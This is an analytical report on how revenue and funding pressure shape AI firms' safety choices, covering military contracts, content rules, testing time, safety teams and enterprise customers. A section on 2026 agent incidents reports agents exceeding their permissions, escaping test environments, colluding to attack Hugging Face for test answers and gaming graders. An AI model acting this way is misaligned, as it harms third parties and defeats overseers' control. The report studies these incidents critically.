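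The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

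### What refusing cost

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. That averages up to $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the company's annual revenue run rate of roughly $14 billion in February 2026.

Anthropic could have lost far more money from the punishment. It told the California court that if all the measures stood, it could lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It put the possible loss in 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". A $3 billion loss, for example, would have been about a fifth of the February run rate.

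Amodei said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, as the Washington judges noted in the April order that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) excerpted. Anthropic had reasons to sound alarmed in court and calm in front of customers, but the two statements also differ in scope. Amodei was talking about the formal designation, which covers work on Pentagon contracts, while the larger estimate included Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors.

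The dispute did some harm to Anthropic's business. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about it, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Lin's March order then limited the harm.

Anthropic also gained from refusing. The Decoder reported that users angry with OpenAI, which had made its own deal with the Pentagon, pushed Claude above ChatGPT to first place in Apple's App Store. Nobody has published a figure for the net effect, but the dispute did not cripple Anthropic, whose revenue rate by the third quarter was more than four times February's. Anthropic still warned in its prospectus that the conflict could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

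Anthropic was also in a good position to refuse. It had raised $30 billion less than two weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum, and the government still wanted its technology. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's new Mythos model despite the ban. A firm with a few months of cash and an ordinary product would have had more reason to give in, particularly if the designation frightened the investors it needed. Even some of Anthropic's investors raised concerns. The case shows that a well-funded firm can hold out against a powerful customer, but not whether it would do so in a bust.

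### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It published much of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. Google reached its own agreement in April. The table compares both companies' terms with those Anthropic had before the dispute.

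| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI, as amended in March 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General rule | A usage policy with some bans | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | Should not be used for mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Not where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Should not be used without appropriate human oversight |
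| Safety filters | Anthropic cannot see prompts or intervene | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google must help adjust them if the government asks |

OpenAI describes its ban on directing autonomous weapons as a "red line", but the contract forbids such use only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI argues that the contract fixes the rules as they stood when it signed. However, the published text mostly refers to "applicable law" and specifies a dated version only for the weapons directive.

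OpenAI relies more on technical limits. It runs the models on cloud servers, keeps its own filters and involves staff with security clearances. It says fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on the weapon, which the contract does not allow. The cloud-only limit makes some uses much harder, though a drone with a good connection could still receive targets from a model running elsewhere. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater".

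OpenAI said it wanted the military to have good AI and hoped to calm the conflict between the government and AI developers. It asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and opposed the designation of Anthropic. It also had a commercial motive, since Anthropic was about to lose a customer. But OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment on the same day, so it did not need the money urgently.

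Google signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon a day after more than 580 employees urged Pichai to refuse, The Next Web reported. The deal gives Google no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. It amended an existing contract worth up to $200 million, eWeek reported in *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026). Google told the Washington Examiner that it was proud to support national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

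In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It seems willing to sell the military a general model but not to build a particular weapon. That distinction may matter little on a classified network, where Google might not learn how the military uses its model.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX (which owns xAI), to run AI on its classified networks. It did not disclose how much, if anything, it would pay them, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". With eight suppliers, the Pentagon can more easily do without one that objects to its terms.

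### OpenAI's postponed adult mode

OpenAI has been much slower to loosen its rules on sexual content. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age, starting that December. He said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive to protect users' mental health, had since reduced the risks, and wanted to "treat adult users like adults".

In December OpenAI moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, and it missed that date too. By September 2026 it had no launch date and the old limits still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

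The feature could bring in more money than a Pentagon contract. Suppose it persuaded 1% of the 1.1 billion weekly users who pay nothing to take the $8 plan:

11 million new subscribers × $8 × 12 months = about $1.06 billion a year

That would be about 3% of the revenue OpenAI expects for 2026. The 1% is a guess, and OpenAI would have to subtract the cost of long conversations. Still, a company that cared only about quick revenue would probably have launched by now, and OpenAI was losing a lot of money throughout the delay.

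The main obstacle to an adult mode is keeping children out. In August 2026 OpenAI began automatically placing young users in a stricter version of ChatGPT (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). In October the child-safety group Common Sense Media found that this version's promised protections did not work properly (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). An adult mode would add another risk, because any teenager the software mistook for an adult could use it. After the lawsuits against Character.AI, OpenAI has good reason to fear such mistakes.

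Advertising may also give OpenAI a reason not to go ahead with the plan. Many companies do not want their brands associated with sexual content, even if OpenAI never shows an ad beside it. A firm that sold only subscriptions would risk less revenue by allowing such content. Revenue pressure can therefore push a firm toward stricter rules in one area while it looks for money in another.

### xAI's permissive rules and the firms that kept their bans

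xAI chose to allow more sexual content than its large rivals. In August 2025 its image and video generator gained a "spicy" setting for sexual material. Around the end of the year, people began asking its chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs posted on X, and Grok produced sexualised images of real people, some of them children.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations, as did California's attorney general. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this turned a tool for making unlawful images into a premium service. Within days xAI also blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

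Limiting the feature to subscribers let xAI earn money from it, so revenue may have played some part. But xAI announced in the same month that it had raised $20 billion. Its permissive rules fit better with Elon Musk's long-standing complaint that other chatbots are too restrictive, and with its need, as a late entrant, to stand out.

Anthropic and Google continued to ban sexually explicit content from their assistants. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said in October 2025 that the company would not build chatbots for erotica. None of the three depends much on individual users paying for a chatbot, so they gave up little by refusing. Their refusal would be stronger evidence of principle if they had OpenAI's losses.

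### Whether looser rules are less safe

A strict rule that nobody can enforce may protect people less than a looser rule with good monitoring. Anthropic's bans on military use existed only in its contracts, and it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. OpenAI accepted weaker wording but kept control of its filters. If those filters work, its agreement could prevent more abuse than Anthropic's old one did. Some cases would be hard to filter, though, because a request to sort a table of phone locations can look the same whether the phones belong to enemy soldiers or American protesters.

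A firm's refusal may also send the customer elsewhere. One of the Pentagon's eight suppliers, the start-up Reflection, makes open-source models, according to DW. A military that runs such a model on its own computers does not need the developer's cooperation. Adults who cannot get erotica from ChatGPT can buy it from companion apps, some of which have fewer safeguards for vulnerable users. A refusal matters more when the firm has the most capable model, because the customer then has to accept something worse.

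These points do not fully apply to Google, which accepted looser wording and also agreed to adjust its filters on request, so it gave up some control of both kinds. The stakes are also higher in military use than with sexual content, which mainly puts users and the people in the images at risk. An unreliable model in charge of weapons could kill people who never chose to use it, and AI surveillance of a whole population could help a government escape democratic control.

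Even if each change is harmless alone, firms that give way once may find it harder to resist the next demand. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Zvi Mowshowitz called "all lawful use" highly unusual contract language. Within about two months of the dispute, OpenAI and Google had both accepted a version of it. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the appeals court's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon.

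Customers can also make a firm tighten its terms, at least when they have a good alternative and the firm's rules are public. OpenAI added its explicit wording against domestic surveillance on March 2, three days after the original deal, while users were leaving for Claude.

An investment bust would probably give the government more leverage over AI firms. Defence budgets do not depend on venture capital, so a contract worth less than 1% of a firm's revenue in 2026 could matter much more if the firm's other customers were cutting back. The firm would also find it harder to pay for a long lawsuit or survive a blacklisting. It would then be more likely to loosen its military rules because it depended on one customer that could punish a refusal than because it needed revenue in general.

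## Shorter testing and faster launches of AI agents

A firm that needs revenue soon can also test its products less before launching them. This is most dangerous with agents, because they can do damage before anyone notices a fault.

### How long a firm would choose to test

Suppose a firm has just finished building an agent. Waiting costs it revenue, but testing reduces the harm the agent is likely to cause. The firm wants the lowest total:

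total cost = A × e^(−kT) + r × T

T is the number of weeks of testing, A is the expected harm if the firm launches with no testing, k is how quickly testing reduces that harm, and r is the revenue the firm loses for each week it waits. It should keep testing until one more week would prevent less harm than it costs in revenue, which happens at:

T = ln(kA ÷ r) ÷ k

In the table, A is $1 billion. In the first four rows, k is 0.5 a week, so each week of testing removes about 39% of the remaining expected harm. The last column includes harm to people outside the firm.

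| Case | Revenue lost per week | Best testing time for the firm | Expected harm left at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | $50 million | 4.6 weeks | $100 million |
| Waiting costs twice as much | $100 million | 3.2 weeks | $200 million |
| Firm bears only half the harm | $50 million | 3.2 weeks | $200 million |
| Both | $100 million | 1.8 weeks | $400 million |
| Testing works twice as fast (k = 1) | $50 million | 3.0 weeks | $50 million |

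A firm in financial trouble could easily be in the fourth row, since it needs the income more and its owners have less to lose. The last row shows that a faster launch isn't necessarily less safe, because better tests allow a firm to launch sooner and with less risk.

A firm that delays a launch loses only the extra income the new product would have brought in. That loss grows when cash is short or when a rival launches something better and customers begin to leave, so a rich firm can cut its testing for the same reason as a poor one.

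### From six months to a few days at OpenAI

In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had only days to evaluate its new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, released in 2023. One current tester called the new approach "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

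OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, which in the formula means a higher k. This is plausible for tests in which software runs a model through thousands of questions and marks the answers, but less convincing for dangers that people find by experimenting. Someone who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

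OpenAI had shortened its testing before. In May 2024 it squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, according to staff who spoke to The Washington Post. The company said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful. Jan Leike, its head of alignment, resigned that month and complained that safety had come second to "shiny products". Windows Central connected his criticism with the later report.

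A shortage of capital doesn't explain either case. OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round 11 days before the Financial Times published its report. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

### Late safety reports

Developers usually publish a report, called a system card or model card, on the tests they ran and the risks they found. In 2025 three large developers launched important products without one.

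| Product | Launch in 2025 | Safety report | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports | February 2 | February 25 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | No separate report | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | 42 days |

Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before launch but had not yet published a model card because the release was experimental. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a separate report because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI published the system card for its deep research agent on the day it extended the agent from its $200-a-month plan to cheaper ones. An adviser to xAI said the company had checked Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

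All of this may be true, since a firm can test a model on time and write up the results late. But people were using the products before outsiders could see what the tests had covered. These firms were not short of money. Google was making large profits, and xAI had raised $10 billion about a week before it launched Grok 4.

Some firms have also stated in their safety policies that their precautions may depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs its tests for severe risks. A clause added in April 2025 allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to remain more protective than the other developer. Google warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on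 whether other developers adopted similar ones.

These clauses depend on what rivals do, not on the firm's finances, but a bust could still trigger them. If a developer close to failure released a dangerous model with few safeguards, OpenAI's clause could allow OpenAI to lower its own safeguards, even if it had plenty of cash.

### Safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Technology companies cut tens of thousands of jobs in 2022 and 2023, after interest rates rose and share prices fell. The cuts at Twitter, Meta and Microsoft give some idea of which safety staff a company keeps when it wants to save money.

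Twitter was under the most financial pressure. Elon Musk's purchase of the company in October 2022 left it with about $13 billion of debt, and he said it was losing more than $4 million a day. A week after the purchase, Twitter dismissed about half its staff. Yoel Roth, then its head of trust and safety, said his department had lost only about 15% of its staff.

This protection was uneven. According to figures later obtained by Australia's online safety regulator, Twitter's trust and safety staff, including contractors, had fallen by 30% by May 2023, while Musk put the cut in the whole workforce at about 80%. But the number of engineers working on safety had also fallen by about 80%, from 279 to 55. Twitter had kept many of the people who reviewed posts but lost most of those who built the tools. It also closed a small team that studied bias and other harms in its algorithms. Twitter made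 these cuts partly to save money, but Musk also wanted looser moderation.

Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022, 13% of its workforce, and another 10,000 the following March. Two months before the first round, it had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in new products. Meta said most of the work would continue elsewhere in the company. At the time it counted about 40,000 people working on safety and security, so the loss of one small team is weak evidence of any change in the total.

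Microsoft cut 10,000 jobs in early 2023, less than 5% of its workforce. It also eliminated its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's principles to AI products. Platformer reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. At the time of the reorganisation, a Microsoft executive told staff that senior managers were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI and said it had more people working on responsible AI across its products than before.

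None of the three companies published enough figures to fully compare safety staff with everyone else. In the cases that became public, small teams that looked for problems in new products suffered most, while the people who dealt with daily abuse fared better, at least at Twitter. This fits the present-value argument, because a website that stops removing abuse can lose advertisers within weeks, while the benefit of finding a design flaw early may come years later.

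An AI developer short of money might make a similar choice. It would probably keep the filters that stop customers from misusing its models, because it would lose business after a public failure. Research on whether future models will stay under human control would be easier to cut.

### The agent incidents of 2026

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its agents took unauthorised actions. Most happened in May or June, and the company found many of them months later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). By September 26, it had warned more than 100 organisations about such activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

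The most serious case came to light in July and involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. Some 700 of them took part in an attack on the website to get the answers to a test, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

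In June an OpenAI agent also gained unauthorised access to a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the Hugging Face attack came mainly from a research model it used only internally, so a rushed launch did not cause it. The company concluded that its models had used forbidden methods to solve hard tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher quoted by Forlini, suspected that the software grading earlier tasks had rewarded cheating it failed to detect.

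Haste in research is a more plausible cause. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that in late May OpenAI saw models escaping from their test environment and let the evaluation continue. Afterwards it extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation, so some of this work had presumably gone unmonitored. Supervising the models more closely and being willing to stop would have taken staff and computing time from other research. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI kept going because of a launch date or a revenue target.

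A shortage of money probably doesn't explain these incidents, because similar ones happened at richer firms. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also got out of internal test environments that same summer. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July.

Anthropic then halted higher-risk kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI did this while burning cash and preparing for a stock market listing, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view, but the pause was short and followed a public embarrassment.

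### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

Anthropic's safety policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to pause regardless of what other developers did, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful developers carried on. It would still consider a delay if it believed that it was ahead of other developers and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

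Anthropic cited competition as its reason for this change, much as OpenAI did in its clause. Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month, so a lack of money was not the cause.

Two months later Anthropic still held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the model too capable at hacking. It offered the model only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair flaws in their software. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

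The release-timing formula helps explain the decision. If the expected harm from an untested model were $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the best testing time in the starting case would double, from 4.6 to 9.2 weeks. Anthropic waited about two months between the restricted release and the general one. It gave up sales to the public meanwhile, but it could still work with large organisations, and the restriction also publicised how powerful the model was.

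### The training delay and the release pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and would wait longer if necessary. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows people's intentions and values. No incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

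He also revealed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and was now moving more than 100 others. Microsoft, by contrast, cut its ethics and society team.

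The safety benefit of the training delay is uncertain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. This estimate covers only timing and would not include any benefit from better security or alignment in the finished model.

Amodei also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but noted that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes compel its choices in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

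### Could a firm short of cash have done the same?

The training delay might be the easier of the two for a firm in trouble. Training a large model costs a lot and earns nothing until the model is released, so delaying it can save cash. A firm that has already committed to pay for the chips saves less, but it may be able to use them to serve customers in the meantime. In a bust, many developers would probably delay training whether or not they cared about safety. Spending that time on security and alignment, as Anthropic says it will, would be harder.

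A release pause costs revenue straight away. If a pause cost Anthropic a tenth of its sales for six weeks, it would lose roughly $0.8 billion at the third-quarter rate of about $1.3 billion a week. That is 0.3% of the $264 billion it had available after its listing. A firm with the same sales but only $10 billion in cash, losing $2 billion a month, would run out of money in five months. The same pause would shorten that by about 12 days.

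A twelve-day pause alone would not ruin the firm, but the firm would be asking investors or lenders for money at the same time, with weaker sales to show them. If the pause caused a funding round to fail, the firm could lose everything, so its managers might well decide to launch with the classifiers they had.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, having fallen below the $83 offer price the week before, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors judged it, especially as Amodei announced several other things that day. Anthropic's listing had also closed ten days earlier, so a fall in the share price could not have reduced the amount it raised.

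Anthropic also delayed a product when it was far smaller. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. So a firm does not need billions of dollars to delay a launch. But Anthropic had raised $580 million in the spring of 2022, had no customers to lose, and had not yet promised its computing suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

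## Whether business customers push AI firms toward safety

An AI firm that needs revenue quickly can also sell to businesses, whose needs differ from those of people who chat for free. A bank that lets an AI agent handle payments loses money if the agent sends one to the wrong account, and may have to explain the mistake to a regulator. The bank will therefore pay for reliability, security and predictable behaviour. If an AI firm earned most of its revenue from such businesses, a shortage of capital could make it more careful, because it would depend more on customers who punish mistakes.

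### How much revenue comes from businesses

The table compares the two largest sellers. In June, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's business share. OpenAI's share comes from an interview with its finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported by 孙 (2026) in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*. The payments company Ramp counts how many of the American businesses in its data pay each developer, and Kharazian (2026) gives the October figures in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The last row, on models that businesses connect to their own software through an API, comes from *2026* (2026) by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

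| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Share of revenue from businesses | About 80% | About half |
| Share of Ramp's businesses that pay it | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| Share of business spending on APIs | 55% | 31% |

The revenue totals are not fully comparable because Anthropic counts everything its cloud partners sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales (凤凰网, *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%*, 2026). Adoption figures also depend on who is counted. Ramp found that 55.9% of its businesses paid for some AI product in September, whereas nearly nine in ten people in a McKinsey survey said their organisation used AI regularly (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026).

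Anthropic's prospectus divides its revenue by customer size. About 11,900 customers that each paid at least $100,000 supplied 74% of revenue in the year to September, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

OpenAI has moved quickly toward business customers. TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reports that, according to Friar, consumers provided 60% of the company's revenue at the start of 2026. In the spring OpenAI missed revenue targets after losing ground to Anthropic in coding and business sales, according to City AM's *The AI bubble has a name*. It then put more resources into Codex, its coding agent, and dropped some other projects, including a video app. In the third quarter its business revenue doubled, while consumer revenue rose 20%.

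Those growth rates imply that businesses added roughly $2.4 billion to OpenAI's quarterly revenue. Advertising was bringing in about $250 million a quarter, based on the $1 billion annual rate OpenAI reported in August. OpenAI pursued both in response to revenue pressure, and business sales brought in far more.

A bust could also reduce what AI firms earn from business customers. Kharazian found that, in Ramp's data, 1% of businesses supply 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. Many of these high-spending customers are technology and finance companies that also depend on venture capital. If investors withdrew, AI firms could lose their own funding and their highest-spending customers in the same year.

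### How a buyer enforces quality

A buyer comparing two agents can add the expected cost of mistakes to the price:

cost per task = price + chance of failure × what a failure costs the buyer

Suppose one agent costs $0.50 a task and fails 2% of the time, and another costs $1.00 and fails 1% of the time. The more expensive agent is the better buy only if a failure costs the buyer more than $50. A failure probably costs more than that for a bank assessing loan applications and less for a shop writing product descriptions.

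A buyer can estimate a model's failure rate by trying it on work already done by hand and counting the errors. Large companies also review a supplier's security before they sign. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* includes an account from a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Eight members of the group negotiated with Anthropic over who holds the data and encryption keys, what automated software can see, and when a person may look. Customers also asked for audit logs they controlled, so they could check who had used their data.

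Contract terms protect buyers less than they appear to when the supplier has something the buyer badly wants. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a data rule that overrode its existing customer agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

A contract can also make the supplier pay for damage. That gives the supplier's insurer a reason to ask about safeguards, but only for losses up to the policy's limit. Anthropic's prospectus warns that catastrophic liabilities could exceed the company's insurance coverage, and a customer can't collect damages from a company that has run out of money.

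Developers have most reason to fear customers switching to another supplier. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of spending by companies buying AI for the first time rose from 50% to 73% in ten weeks early in 2026. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which is less than 11 weeks of sales at its third-quarter rate. Most of its future income therefore depends on customers continuing to choose Claude.

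But customers switch AI providers for many reasons. Sacra notes that the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product. And according to Ramp's economist, cited by AI Directory, Anthropic's best month for winning business customers was the month the Pentagon called it a supply-chain risk.

### What buyers choose when they have to compromise

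Menlo Ventures concludes that "money follows capability". It estimates that the frontier developers' share of business spending on deployed AI rose from 50% to 69% in a year. Open-source models accounted for 19% of use but only 4% of spending.

Ramp's purchase data shows that businesses will pay only so much for the best model. Fable 5 was the most capable model in July 2026 and cost about twice as much as OpenAI's flagship. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that in Fable's first month, it made up 6% of the tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. OpenAI's flagship made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending there. The businesses in this sample were somewhat more technical than those in Ramp's usual sample, so the typical company probably used Fable even less.

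Price has become more important since then. Friar told OpenAI's shareholders that business customers were now "focusing on cost per unit of intelligence". Kharazian found that the average price of a token fell 21% in one month in the autumn. In a bust, customers short of cash would probably care about price even more, and some would accept a higher failure rate to save money now.

We cannot tell from purchase data how much reliability matters separately from capability, because more capable models usually make fewer mistakes. One hint is that coding tools and chatbots take 76% of the $77.3 billion that businesses spend on AI applications, which Menlo Ventures attributes partly to the ease of checking the results. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Buyers can enforce quality well in that kind of work, but much less well when nobody finds out for years whether advice was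 good.

### Anthropic's data-retention rule

Some businesses use AI models under "zero data retention", meaning the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it ended this arrangement for its most capable models and began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days. It said it did this for safety, because a skilled attacker can split a cyberattack into many harmless-looking requests across several sessions and accounts, and software that checks each request separately and then deletes it will miss the pattern.

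The rule was a problem for many customers, especially in regulated industries. A law firm may have promised its clients that no outsider will see their documents. Adding a vendor that stores sensitive data can also require notifying every client and rewriting contracts.

OpenAI saw an opportunity, and on August 19 it previewed a system that would detect misuse without keeping customers' data (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). Two weeks later Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). It had worked with more than 100 customers on a replacement, so that work must have begun before OpenAI's announcement. By late November business customers could keep their prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data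 retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*).

According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus discusses these problems on page 49. He counts them among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter, along with unpopular models and a strong new one from OpenAI. In *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (Hammond, 2026), analysts and investors blamed Fable's slow sales mainly on its price, and Kharazian said the retention rules had also hurt sales. The article attributes those rules to the Trump administration, but Anthropic presents them as its own policy. The administration did force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for part of June, which makes the effect of the rules even harder to isolate.

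Anthropic probably lost some sales because of a safeguard, and it changed the safeguard within three months, before its stock market listing. Customers wanted more security for their own data, including protection from Anthropic itself. That conflicted with Anthropic's ability to see what people were doing with its models.

The replacement may be a good compromise. Anthropic's software still scans a rolling window of a customer's traffic for signs of stolen passwords or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. This is stricter than the old zero-retention contracts, under which nobody could look for patterns over time. Engineering partly resolved the conflict between privacy and monitoring, and customers' complaints gave Anthropic a reason to do that work.

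It also has two weaknesses. First, warnings go to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. This works well if a thief has stolen the customer's password, but badly if the customer is misusing the model. Second, until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without any data retention, although it had just explained why effective detection required storing data.

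Ordinary users had less influence. Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans, and it told those users that the new rule changed nothing for them.

Another complaint about Fable 5 had a similar result. Anthropic had designed the model to pass some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to make the switch visible after AI researchers objected. The customers got Anthropic to be open about the safeguard, which is valuable, but they had no interest in making it stronger.

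### Whether customers punish guessing

Any business should dislike a chatbot that invents an answer when it doesn't know one, and the leading models differ greatly in how often they do this. For the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often the model gave an answer instead of saying that it did not know. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October 2026, the firm put this rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November it measured 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

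A high rate matters less if the model knows more, since:

share of answers that are wrong = share of questions not answered correctly × guess rate

Suppose one hypothetical model answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest, so it gives wrong answers to about 24% of all questions. Another answers only 40% correctly but guesses wrong on just 11% of the rest, or about 7% of all questions. A company that can easily check answers might prefer the first model, but a hospital should probably prefer the second.

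Sales have not tracked the guess rates so far. OpenAI and Anthropic remained far ahead among businesses in October, when spending on their tokens rose by 2.1% and 0.5% respectively. Google's share of API spending fell from 21% to 9% over the year to September, before these tests. OpenAI's revenue had stalled before GPT-6.2 came out, so that model's guessing cannot have started the stall.

Large companies need more than a month or two to notice a difference, test it and move their work. Many of the biggest buyers also use the models to write code, where recalling facts matters less. If Gemini's share has not recovered by mid-2027 and its guess rate is still much lower, that would be strong evidence against the claim that businesses reward reliability.

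### Harm to people outside the contract

Reliability means a product does what the buyer wants. It protects other people only when their interests match the buyer's. In the earlier example, a failure might cost the buyer $30 and people outside the contract another $100.

| | Price per task | Chance of failure | Total cost to the buyer | Total cost to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper agent | $0.50 | 2% | $1.10 | $3.10 |
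| More reliable agent | $1.00 | 1% | $1.30 | $2.30 |

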